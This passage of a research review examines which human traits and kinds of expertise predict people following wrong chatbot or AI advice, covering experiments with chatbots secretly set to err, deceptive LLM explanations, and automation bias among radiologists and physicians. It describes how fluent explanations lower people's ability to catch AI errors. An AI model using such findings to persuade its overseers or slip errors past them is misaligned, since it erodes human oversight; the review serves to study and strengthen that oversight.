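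The evidence on need for cognition is mixed. *New study links cognitive style to health misinformation detection* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Joey George of Iowa State University showed 508 American adults ten social media posts about health, six of them false or misleading. People high in need for cognition were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 60% for those low in it. But the trait made a difference for only 35% of the posts. Politics mattered for another 15%, all on disputed COVID-19 topics, and neither mattered for the remaining half. Whether a trait seems important can therefore depend on which items a researcher chooses.

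### Repetition also sways good reasoners

If reflective people are better at spotting false headlines, they might also resist the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim more believable. *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences* (De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, 2020) reports seven studies of this question, with 2,196 participants. In the first, 207 students took a 12-minute test of fluid intelligence and read 20 trivia statements, such as "Othello was the last opera of Verdi". Five to seven days later they judged ten of those statements and ten new ones, calling 64% of the repeated statements true, compared with 42% of the new ones.

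The effect appeared in all seven studies, and people who scored higher on cognitive tests were not reliably less prone to it. For intelligence, the combined data were about 21 times as likely if there was no link as if there was one. For the CRT, they were about 8 times as likely, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. People who scored high on a questionnaire about analytic thinking, with statements such as "I enjoy intellectual challenges", were more prone to the effect in one study and less prone in another, and there was no link overall.

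These studies can't exclude a weak link. All three that measured intelligence calculated each person's susceptibility to repetition as the difference between two averages of ten answers each, and such scores are noisy. But the finding fits the results of headline studies. In Sultan and colleagues' analysis, familiarity had a large effect on how readily people accepted headlines but no clear effect on how well they told true ones from false ones. A reflective person may be better than most at telling true claims from false ones, yet just as swayed by familiarity. If polished prose affects belief as repetition does, intelligence tests and the CRT will not identify the people least affected by it.

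### What may not carry over to AI

In many headline studies, the real headlines came from mainstream outlets and the fake ones from dubious websites. Gawronski, Ng and Luke point out that reflective people may have done well by looking at the source rather than judging the claim. Sultan and colleagues found that people were better at telling real headlines from fake ones when they could see the source, by 0.44. The American Psychological Association's statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* adds that people find sources that share their politics more credible. A chatbot's right and wrong answers all come from the same source, so its name doesn't help users tell them apart.

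Roozenbeek and colleagues showed people headlines without sources and found that the CRT predicted performance only weakly. Reflective people may therefore have done better in other studies partly because they noticed sources. But noticing sources can't explain their whole advantage, because Gawronski, Ng and Luke found that making people reflect more as they read helped them tell true from false even without sources.

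A headline also makes a claim without giving reasons, so readers can judge it only against what they already know. A chatbot usually gives reasons, which may contain a flaw that a careful reader can find or may persuade someone who would have doubted the claim alone. Chatbots can also answer objections, as the advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments did. None of the headline studies tested how people respond when their objections are answered.

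Research on corrections comes a little closer, because people have to reconsider a claim after reading an argument against it. In *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024) gave participants a news article that blamed an Estonian company's financial losses on its policy of letting employees choose their own hours. A fact-check then explained that the losses came from expired supply contracts. In two experiments, with 355 and 725 people, those with higher fluid intelligence (reasoning ability) changed their attitude to flexible hours more after reading the correction. Need for cognition (enjoyment of thinking) made no significant difference. Reasoning ability may have mattered more because people had to see that the new explanation undermined the old one. But the correction here was right and nobody defended the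 original claim, whereas a chatbot may defend its mistake.

False AI answers may also be harder to spot than fake headlines, many of which are implausible on their face. One of Pennycook and Rand's fake headlines was about Iceland paying immigrants $5,000 a month to marry Icelandic women. Sultan and colleagues' participants had an average d' of 1.19 for headlines, while the scores in Steyvers and colleagues' study of AI answers correspond to a d' of about 0.33, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

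When Pennycook and Rand analysed their political headlines individually, they found that people with higher CRT scores gave implausible headlines lower accuracy ratings and plausible ones higher ratings. Reflective people seem to have compared each headline with their sense of how the world works. This method catches implausible falsehoods but misses plausible ones, such as fluent but wrong answers. On an unfamiliar subject, a reflective person who relies on plausibility could be as likely as anyone else, or even more likely, to accept a wrong answer.

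## Which traits predict following a wrong chatbot, and how firmly?

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 measured people's traits and their responses to AI advice. Four of them included wrong advice, and people followed much of it. The findings differ on who followed it most.

### A chatbot secretly set to be wrong

Shaw and Nave ran the most direct test. In their first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory typed answers to seven CRT questions. A third worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short justification.

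Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d' of about 0.62 and a c of about −1.14, so people were poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones and very ready to accept both. They got 46% of questions right without a chatbot, 71% when one was available and right, and 32% when one was available and wrong. People with a chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% versus 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

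Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which means deliberately using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task. But the experiment recorded people's answers and not their reasoning, so a participant who studied the chatbot's justification and found it convincing would also count as surrendering.

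The 79.8% also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first. The random assignment allows a rough estimate of how many. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all questions, and people consulted it on 53% of them. If it affected only those questions, it lowered accuracy on them by about 27 points. So it probably caused about 27 of every 80 wrong answers that people shared with it, and they would have got most of the others wrong anyway. A trait that helps people solve CRT questions will therefore reduce how often they "follow" a wrong chatbot, even if it doesn't make them more critical of chatbots.

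### One summary, several results

According to Shaw and Nave's abstract, people with higher trust in AI, lower need for cognition and lower fluid intelligence surrendered more across the studies. The separate analyses are less consistent. The table gives odds ratios per standard deviation of each trait. A ratio of 2 means that someone one standard deviation above average has twice an average person's odds.

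| Outcome | Trust in AI | Fluid intelligence | Need for cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the chatbot (Study 1) | 1.64 | 0.70 (not significant) | 0.65 |
| Following it once consulted (Study 1) | 3.47 | 0.23 | 0.74 (not significant) |
| Following it once consulted (Study 2) | 2.51 | 1.09 (not significant) | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Accuracy gap between right and wrong chatbot (all studies) | 2.81 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
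| Following a wrong answer rather than correcting it (all studies) | 4.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

In Study 1, trust and fluid intelligence both strongly predicted whether people followed wrong answers. Someone with an 80% chance of following a wrong answer would have about a 93% chance if they were one standard deviation higher in trust, or about a 48% chance if they were instead one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence. These estimates are imprecise, and the 48% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 64%.

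People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, consulted the chatbot less and were more accurate on the questions where it was wrong. But when they did consult it, they followed it about as often as anyone else, or at most slightly less. Much of their advantage therefore seems to come from consulting the chatbot less, which is of little use to an overseer, whose job is to read its output.

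In Study 2, all 485 participants had access to the chatbot, and half of them had a time limit. Only trust predicted whether they followed its advice. But this analysis counted right and wrong advice together, which could hide an effect of intelligence if more intelligent people follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. The result is compatible with Study 1, and would make sense if fluid intelligence improved discrimination (d') without changing the acceptance threshold (c). Trust increased following overall, as a lower threshold would.

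The paper also reports that people who used the chatbot at least twice in Study 2 scored lower on need for cognition, with a very small p-value. That test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom, far more than the number of participants, so it apparently counted each person several times. A separate analysis of the same relationship found only a trend that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Shaw and Nave then pooled their experiments, with 1,372 people in total, and used two new measures. One was the gap in accuracy between questions where the chatbot was right and questions where it was wrong. On average, the odds of a correct answer were 16 times as high when the chatbot was right. That ratio would be about 45 for someone one standard deviation above average in trust, about 13 for someone equally far above average in need for cognition, and about 11 for someone equally far above average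 in fluid intelligence. All three effects were significant, but the one for need for cognition was small. The gap also includes questions on which people never opened the chat, so it reflects both whether they consulted the chatbot and whether they followed its answer.

The other measure used only cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They followed it in 73.2% of these cases, rejected its answer and gave the right one in 19.7%, and rejected its answer but still got the question wrong in 7.1%. Shaw and Nave compared the first group with the second, which they labelled cognitive offloading even though these people had overruled the chatbot. The comparison leaves out the third group, although an overseer who rejects a wrong answer is useful even without knowing the right one. It therefore measures skill at CRT questions as well as scepticism. Need for cognition has a large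 effect only in this analysis.

The abstract's summary fits the pooled analyses but doesn't show how the traits differ. Trust mattered in every analysis. Fluid intelligence mattered when researchers looked at wrong advice separately. Need for cognition had a small or uncertain effect on following the chatbot unless people also had to find the right answer.

### Does trust come first?

Trust also had a clear effect in an experiment with a different kind of advice. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their rating. Some saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation written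 by GPT-3, which is much older than today's models. False headlines averaged about 1.7 when the label was right, 2.4 when it was wrong, and 2.6 when a wrong label came with an explanation.

People rated a false headline that the chatbot had labelled true about a third of a point higher for each additional standard deviation of trust. Danry and colleagues conclude that trust played no role in the additional persuasion that came from explanations, meaning that trust mattered about as much with explanations as without them. A further 610 people, who judged trivia instead of headlines, showed the same pattern.

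In a study of moral arguments, neither general trust in AI nor previous use of a language model predicted who changed their judgment. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version they could divert it with a switch so that it killed one person instead, and in the other they could stop it by pushing a man off a footbridge. Each participant then watched a video of ChatGPT writing out an argument against their own judgment. Afterwards, 32% changed sides in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case.

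The small sample alone doesn't explain the difference from Shaw and Nave. By a standard approximation, a study of 130 people would usually detect an odds ratio of about 1.7 per standard deviation, and Shaw and Nave's figure for trust was 3.47. The task may matter more. Someone stuck on a maths puzzle can defer to a chatbot they consider competent, whereas a moral argument gives them reasons they can weigh regardless of what they think of its source. Trolley problems also have no agreed right answer, so a participant who was persuaded to change sides wasn't necessarily misled.

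Another possible explanation is that all three research teams asked about trust after the task. A person who catches a chatbot's mistake may trust it less afterwards, and a person who has just taken its advice may call it trustworthy to justify that choice. In both cases the behaviour would influence the trust score, so the score would look like a better predictor than it is. This problem should be worst in Danry and colleagues' study, where the questions were about the AI system that had just given the advice. It should be mildest in Tamura and colleagues' study, where the questions were about AI in general, with statements such as "AI generally produces correct results". The results fit that order, with the link between trust and following the advice strongest in Danry and colleagues' study and weakest in Tamura and colleagues'.

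Reverse causation probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, nobody learned which answers were wrong, so people who missed a mistake had no new reason to distrust the chatbot. Trust also predicted how often people consulted the chatbot, which they often decided to do before seeing its answer. But someone choosing overseers would need to measure candidates' trust before they start work, and none of these studies shows how well that would predict their behaviour.

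Low trust also doesn't guarantee resistance. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, an adviser argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and participants saw the right answer after each conversation. They later rated the adviser's reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, but it had persuaded them on 61% of the final questions, which were about things they had been unsure of.

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. If trust in AI mainly lowers people's threshold for accepting its answers, that error rate makes trust look more harmful than it would be with a reliable system.

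### Reasoning ability and reflection

Fluid intelligence had the strongest protective effect in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, but the task suited people who reason well. CRT questions are short puzzles that contain everything needed to solve them, so a good reasoner can work out the answer and see that the chatbot's is different. This ability helps an overseer who checks such problems, but the result is weaker evidence about questions that nobody can settle by reasoning alone, such as whether two drugs interact.

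Shaw and Nave could not separate cognitive reflection from the task itself, but Danry and colleagues tested it with three Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) questions at the end of their study. Higher scores did not significantly reduce the effect of wrong labels, with or without an explanation. This is surprising because the CRT consistently predicts how well people tell real headlines from fake ones when no AI is involved.

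Danry and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the CRT gave no clear protection. People may defer to the AI and stop judging for themselves. They also suggest that explanations may overwhelm people with unfamiliar information, so that reflection no longer helps. This can't be the main reason, because the CRT gave no clear protection against bare labels either, and those contain no such information. Their third suggestion is that reflective people may already have been judging headlines about as well as they could. But wrong labels made participants' judgments considerably worse, so reflective people could still have done better than others by resisting them. Deference fits the results best, although the experiment didn't test it directly.

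The test's shortness is a more ordinary explanation, but it matters less than the margin of error. A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and that rise was an estimated 0.10 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in CRT score. If the three CRT questions were as unreliable as the three in Roozenbeek and colleagues' headline study, correcting for this would raise that estimate only to about 0.13. Before that correction, the margin of error runs from a reduction of about 0.24, a third of the label's effect, to a slight increase. Danry and colleagues' results therefore rule out strong protection from reflection, but not a modest benefit.

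It is even less certain whether explanations weaken the benefit of reflection. The CRT's effect on following wrong advice differed by an estimated 0.13 between people who saw explanations and people who didn't. That would be enough to cancel the CRT's small benefit, but a difference between two effects is hard to measure precisely, and the plausible range runs from −0.05 to 0.31.

Some participants evidently thought about the explanations. Danry and colleagues classified an explanation as logically valid if the label would have to be right whenever the explanation was true. When a wrong explanation for a false headline failed this test, people believed the headline less, by about 0.35 points. But checking the logic of a valid argument doesn't reveal whether a premise is false. Suppose an AI system argues that a bridge is safe because all its cables passed inspection, and any bridge whose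 cables all pass is safe. If two cables had in fact failed, a careful reader could confirm that the conclusion follows without discovering the failures.

Tamura and colleagues measured ability much more thoroughly, with a full intelligence test the day before the dilemmas. Older people who changed sides in the footbridge case had lower scores on nine of the test's ten parts. But there was no such difference among older people in the switch case, or among students in either case. The students' IQ scores varied only about half as much as the older group's, which would make any link harder to find among them. That can't explain the lack of a link among older people in the switch case, because the same people took part in both cases.

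The older group also changed sides more often than the students, at 39% versus 23% in the switch case and 41% versus 32% in the footbridge case. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the researchers calculated that their comparison of age groups could reliably detect only an odds ratio of about 3.5 or more. The difference is also hard to attribute to age because only 12% of the older group had used a language model before, compared with 84% of the students.

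Narrow samples are a weak explanation for the wider disagreement about intelligence. A trait usually looks less important in a group of similar people, but Shaw and Nave found their largest effect of fluid intelligence in a university laboratory and none in Study 2, where most participants came from an online panel and were probably more varied. Counting right and wrong advice together better explains that result.

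### Enjoying thought

The best evidence that need for cognition protects people comes from conversations in which an AI argues for its answer. In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, 671 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size. They then received AI advice on five of the questions, usually in a conversation of up to five minutes, and answered again. Afterwards they completed a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion with ten subscales, one of which measured need for cognition.

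For each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, the adviser's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower, and people's confidence moved 3.6 points less towards its answer. With ten subscales, one or two may appear to matter by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the result for confidence remained significant (p = 0.009), while the one for success narrowly missed the usual cut-off (p = 0.054). No other subscale remained significant for either outcome, including a liking for advertising and a tendency to act without planning, which had shown weaker links with being persuaded.

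This finding is less firm than it may seem, for two reasons. First, the questionnaire as a whole had only weak and inconsistent links with persuasion within each experiment, and the pattern became clear only when the researchers pooled all three. Second, they analysed right and wrong advice together. They adjusted for whether the advice was right, but did not report whether people high in need for cognition were better at telling right advice from wrong. Such people may just be harder to persuade, even when the advice is right.

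The effect is nevertheless close in size to what Shaw and Nave found. If an adviser would otherwise persuade 60% of people, a drop of 3.9 points is an odds ratio of about 0.85. Shaw and Nave's estimates for following were 0.74 and 0.84. Their results were not significant and one of Jones and colleagues' was, but the estimates are compatible with the same small effect. An effect of this size is easy to miss in a few hundred people, particularly with a questionnaire as short as Shaw and Nave's, which had only five statements.

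Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting a fluent, detailed argument takes effort, which people low in need for cognition may be less willing to make. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the effect should be larger for long arguments than for short ones, but they do not report that comparison.

In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave also measured need for closure, the desire for a definite answer. People who scored higher were more likely to follow the chatbot (odds ratio 2.11). The plausible range is 1.05 to 4.25, so the effect could be large or almost nothing. They did not measure need for closure in the later experiments.

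### Leaving the decision to someone else

How people generally make decisions could also affect how they use AI. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, studied 810 volunteers from 69 countries. Each judged whether ten statements about food, such as "pregnant women should eat for two", were facts or myths. They could click to see ChatGPT's verdict on each statement, and click again for its explanation. Six of the ten verdicts were right, and the instructions warned that the AI might be wrong.

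The researchers were particularly interested in buckpassing, the tendency to leave decisions to others. A typical item on the scale is "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." People high in buckpassing looked at the AI's verdict on 33% of statements, compared with 25% for people low in it. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, the link was only marginally significant. Buckpassers also spent less time on the explanations and reported relying on the AI more. People high in vigilance, the tendency to gather information carefully before deciding, spent more time on the explanations.

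Mei and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that buckpassers are more susceptible to misinformation from AI. Accuracy was 68% for people high in buckpassing and 71% for people low in it, and it did not differ significantly between decision-making styles. The study also doesn't show that buckpassers were more likely than others to accept a wrong verdict once they had seen it. Asking for advice often and reading it quickly are plausible risk factors, but neither shows that a person was misled.

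Consulting the AI was risky for everyone. When its verdict was wrong, people who looked at it judged 23% of statements correctly, compared with 57% for those who didn't. Part of that difference must come from people looking when they were unsure. When the verdict was right, people who looked were correct 90% of the time. They therefore accepted 90% of right verdicts and 77% of wrong ones, which gives a d' of about 0.54 and a c of about −1.01. Both figures are close to those from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, although the tasks and participants were very different.

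### How firmly each trait predicts following

People's confidence in their own answer to a particular question may be a better predictor of whether they follow a chatbot than their general traits are. In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants were harder to persuade when they started out more confident. Tamura and colleagues found that people who considered a dilemma difficult were more likely to change sides in both cases, and that people who were unsure of their judgment were more likely to do so in the switch case.

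Confidence seems to protect right answers more than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues estimated that an AI adviser would persuade 82% of people who started with the right answer and were 50% confident in it, but only 60% of those who were 90% confident. For people who started with the wrong answer, the figures were 83% and 77%. High confidence is still a poor guide to who is right, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Confidence also changes from one question to the next, so it is better for identifying risky decisions than risky people.

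The table ranks the general traits by how strongly and consistently they predict following AI advice. The odds ratios are again for one standard deviation.

| Trait | Strength | Consistency | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Strong: 3.47 for following wrong advice | Clear in two of three studies | People reported their trust after the task |
| Fluid intelligence or general reasoning ability | Strong in one experiment: 0.23 | Mixed: no effect when right and wrong advice were combined, and a link in only one of two moral dilemmas | Ability also helps people solve the test questions themselves |
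| Need for cognition | Weak: about 0.74 to 0.85 for following or being persuaded | Same direction in two studies, but often not significant | It may make people harder to persuade of the truth as well |
| Need for closure | Moderate: 2.11 | One experiment | The effect was barely significant |
| Buckpassing | Weak: more requests for advice | One study | Accuracy did not clearly differ |
| Cognitive reflection | No clear effect | Two groups in one study | The test had three questions and could have missed a modest benefit |

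Need for closure and buckpassing rank above cognitive reflection only because each had some detectable link with how people used AI. The evidence that reflection improves judgment is much stronger when no AI is involved. The table omits actively open-minded thinking because none of the five studies measured it. However, it was the best predictor of how well people told true headlines from false ones in Roozenbeek and colleagues' study.

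## Does knowing the subject, or knowing about AI, protect people?

Trust and reasoning ability are general traits, but most employers would choose an overseer based on what they know. A hospital that needs someone to check an AI tool's diagnoses will look for a doctor, perhaps one who has taken a course on AI.

"Expertise" can mean four things. Tested knowledge is what a person gets right without help, and self-rated knowledge is how much they think they know. Professional experience is time or seniority in a job. Knowledge of AI is understanding how the systems work and where they fail. A heart surgeon with 30 years of experience may know little about skin disease, think they know a lot about it, and never have used a chatbot.

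### Thinking one knows the subject

Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability, the subjects of most of their questions. The ratings ranged from none (19%) to advanced (3%). People who rated themselves higher were more confident and more accurate before they spoke to the adviser, but they were no harder to persuade. Self-rated expertise had no significant link with persuasion in physics, logic or the three subjects combined (p = 0.40). In probability, people who claimed more expertise were slightly easier to persuade.

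Jones and colleagues suggest that expertise may protect people less than a willingness to think carefully about an argument. Their data can't settle this, because self-rated expertise was a poor measure of knowledge. Each additional unit of it raised the odds of a right answer by only about 7%, which is less than two percentage points for someone who is right half the time. The researchers also chose questions that people find difficult. Students in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing between the two possible answers. A physics course may not help much with such questions, and hardly anyone in the experiments claimed to be advanced. The result is a good reason not to select overseers by asking how expert they are, but it is weak evidence about real experts.

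In Danry and colleagues' experiment with AI labels on news headlines, participants rated their knowledge of each headline's topic from 1 to 5, and those with higher ratings were sometimes misled more. When the AI gave a correct label without an explanation, they believed true headlines more and false ones less. When a wrong label had no explanation, self-rated knowledge made no clear difference. But when a wrong label came with an explanation, belief in false headlines was a further 0.18 points higher for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge (p = 0.02).

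Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is one reason. People who call themselves knowledgeable often overestimate what they know. Someone who has read a few articles about vaccines may recognize half the terms in a false explanation, feel qualified to judge it, and approve it. The researchers also suggest that an explanation may make the AI seem more expert than the reader.

Participants rated their knowledge, like their trust, after they had seen the AI's feedback, so accepting an explanation may instead have made them feel well informed. The result could also be due to chance, since this was one of several exploratory tests and the matching result for true headlines was not significant.

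Danry and colleagues call for an objective measure of knowledge, which could help decide between these explanations. Suppose two people both rate their knowledge of a topic at 4 out of 5, but in a quiz before the experiment, one gets nine of ten questions right and the other gets three. If overconfidence is the problem, the AI should mislead the second person more than the first. If it misleads both equally, even real knowledge offers no protection against a good explanation. If ratings collected before the AI's feedback don't predict who is misled, the original result probably came from when the ratings were collected.

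### What people can do without help

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how well people did a task without AI before they did it with AI's help. *Nature Medicine* published the study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 people with no medical background looked at 12 photographs of skin and judged whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two.

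AI help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Some participants also saw an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy improved only because the AI was usually right. If those two effects stayed the same, the advice would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right less than about 61% of the time.

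Xu and colleagues labelled participants "deferential" if, after seeing the AI's advice, they were wrong on every photograph the AI had got wrong. Without AI, these participants had been right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. Describing this result in an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe writes that the most deferential users performed worst on their own.

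That result may overstate how much tested knowledge protects people, because the two photographs that decided who was deferential also counted towards unaided accuracy. Someone who misjudged both without the AI's help would score lower on the unaided test, and would then count as deferential without having changed an answer. The 6.7-point gap is less than one photograph out of 12, so this overlap could explain much of it. Comparing the groups on the other ten photographs would be a fairer test.

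### Years on the job

The effect of experience is easier to see in radiologists, because researchers can give the same scans to beginners and veterans. Dratsch and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. They also saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers had supplied the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

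The table uses accuracy figures from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The last column is a rough calculation of discrimination (d'). It assumes that every incorrect rating a radiologist gave after a wrong suggestion was copied from that suggestion. If some were other mistakes, the true values are higher.

| Experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Fall in points | Approximate d' |
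|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 | 0.8 |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would miss the benefit of senior radiologists. When the AI was wrong, moderate experience helped very little. The very experienced radiologists did better, but they still gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases.

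These falls overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they are measured against how radiologists did with right suggestions, not how they did unaided. Right suggestions presumably helped some radiologists who would have made mistakes alone. The groups were also small, averaging nine people. And the radiologists saw a suggested category rather than a persuasive paragraph, so the study doesn't show whether experience protects people from fluent writing.

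*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in arteries), once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, including a harmless widening where a small artery branches off.

On scans where the AI gave a false alarm, inexperienced readers correctly rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Correct readings fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

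Without AI, the very experienced readers were no better than the beginners at recognizing these healthy scans. Their advantage was that the AI didn't change their minds. They may have had better reasons for their ratings, or may just have been more reluctant to take advice. Only better reasons would help them tell right findings from wrong ones, and these figures can't show which explanation is correct because they cover only false alarms. With so few readers, one very experienced reader who was unusually stubborn could also make a large difference.

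### Did the physicians resist?

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 primary care physicians, who had an average of six years in practice. Their task was harder than the public's. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin disease. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Wrong AI advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, calls expertise a "firewall".

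However, the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall, because without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy also doesn't measure every case in which the AI misled someone. If a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, her score stays the same.

The physicians also left much of the good advice unused. With AI help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time, although the AI was right far more often. If they resisted bad advice, it may have been partly because they were reluctant to accept any advice, which doesn't require being better at telling good advice from bad.

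Xu and colleagues gave the same photographs to 320 medical students to check whether task difficulty explained the difference from the public. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. People with more expertise in skin disease were also less likely to be deferential. Columbia DBMI concludes that resilience grew with clinical experience.

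The label "deferential" is even less reliable here than it was for the public. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time. If the AI is wrong about two cases, she will also get both wrong 78% of the time, so she can easily be labeled deferential without following any advice. Students who know less will get the label more often for the same reason. The comparison shows that people with more medical knowledge were right more often when the AI was wrong, but it doesn't show that they were better at resisting its advice. A better measure would be how often each group adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis after giving a different one.

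### Knowing about AI

A course on AI could help even people who don't know the subject well enough to judge an answer, if it taught them when to be suspicious. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

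The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional medical resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

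The physicians' average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18 points.

Those averages include the three cases without errors. If the groups did equally well on those, the share of correct diagnoses on the three flawed cases fell by about 37 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If only they were harmed, the share on flawed cases fell by around 50 points among those who consulted it.

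Physicians in the trial were still misled by ChatGPT's mistakes after 20 hours of training. Because all of them had taken the training, the trial can't show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done worse. A trial that randomly assigned the training could test this. The physicians also had medical knowledge and other resources to check ChatGPT's answers against, but at an average of 12.5 minutes per case, they may not have used them much.

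Two other studies of AI literacy, or knowledge of how AI works and how to use it, seem to conflict. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it. They think this is because AI seems magical to these people, especially when it does something that appears to require human qualities. They did not find that people with low literacy were more willing because they thought AI was more capable or more ethical. This suggests that knowing more about AI makes people more cautious about using it.

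*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes et al.) suggests that using AI may improve people's performance but also make them overconfident. In the study, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Participants with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately.

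The findings are compatible because Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI, while Fernandes and colleagues measured how people rated their own performance with it. A software engineer might refuse to let a chatbot write a condolence letter because she knows how it produces text. She might still use one to analyse a contract and be too sure of the result because she thinks she can handle its weaknesses.

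Neither result shows whether people with high AI literacy are better at rejecting wrong answers while accepting right ones. But overestimating their own performance is a serious problem for overseers, because those who feel sure they caught the errors have less reason to check again.

### Knowing enough to check, and checking

Subject knowledge should help most when people can work out an answer without the AI, and actually do so. Orson Xu, the lead author of the dermatology study, told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and tests the AI against it, while a layperson may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. If the AI describes a mole's irregular border, for example, the clinician can check that description against the photograph, but the layperson may rely mostly on the description.

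This account is plausible, but it fits the scan studies better than Xu's own study, in which the physicians usually had the wrong diagnosis in mind. Radiologists could examine the image themselves, and the most experienced were the least affected by wrong suggestions. In Danry and colleagues' study, people judging headlines could only compare the AI's explanation with what they remembered, and feeling knowledgeable did not protect them.

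An experiment by Xu and colleagues also gives some support to the idea that experts need to form their own view. They randomly assigned some participants to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion and others afterwards. Among physicians who received explanations from a language model, the share labelled deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the suggestion first. But the physicians' final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, and the label has the faults already described, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

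Whether someone can check an answer depends on the question as well as the person. An electrician can find a fault in an AI-drawn wiring diagram by tracing the circuit. If the AI cites a safety regulation that doesn't exist, an electrician with 20 years of experience may not notice the mistake, but looking up the regulation will reveal it. A specialist who approves 200 reports in an afternoon may know enough to catch every error and still miss many, because she has formed her own opinion on only a few.

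## How much depends on the situation and not the person?

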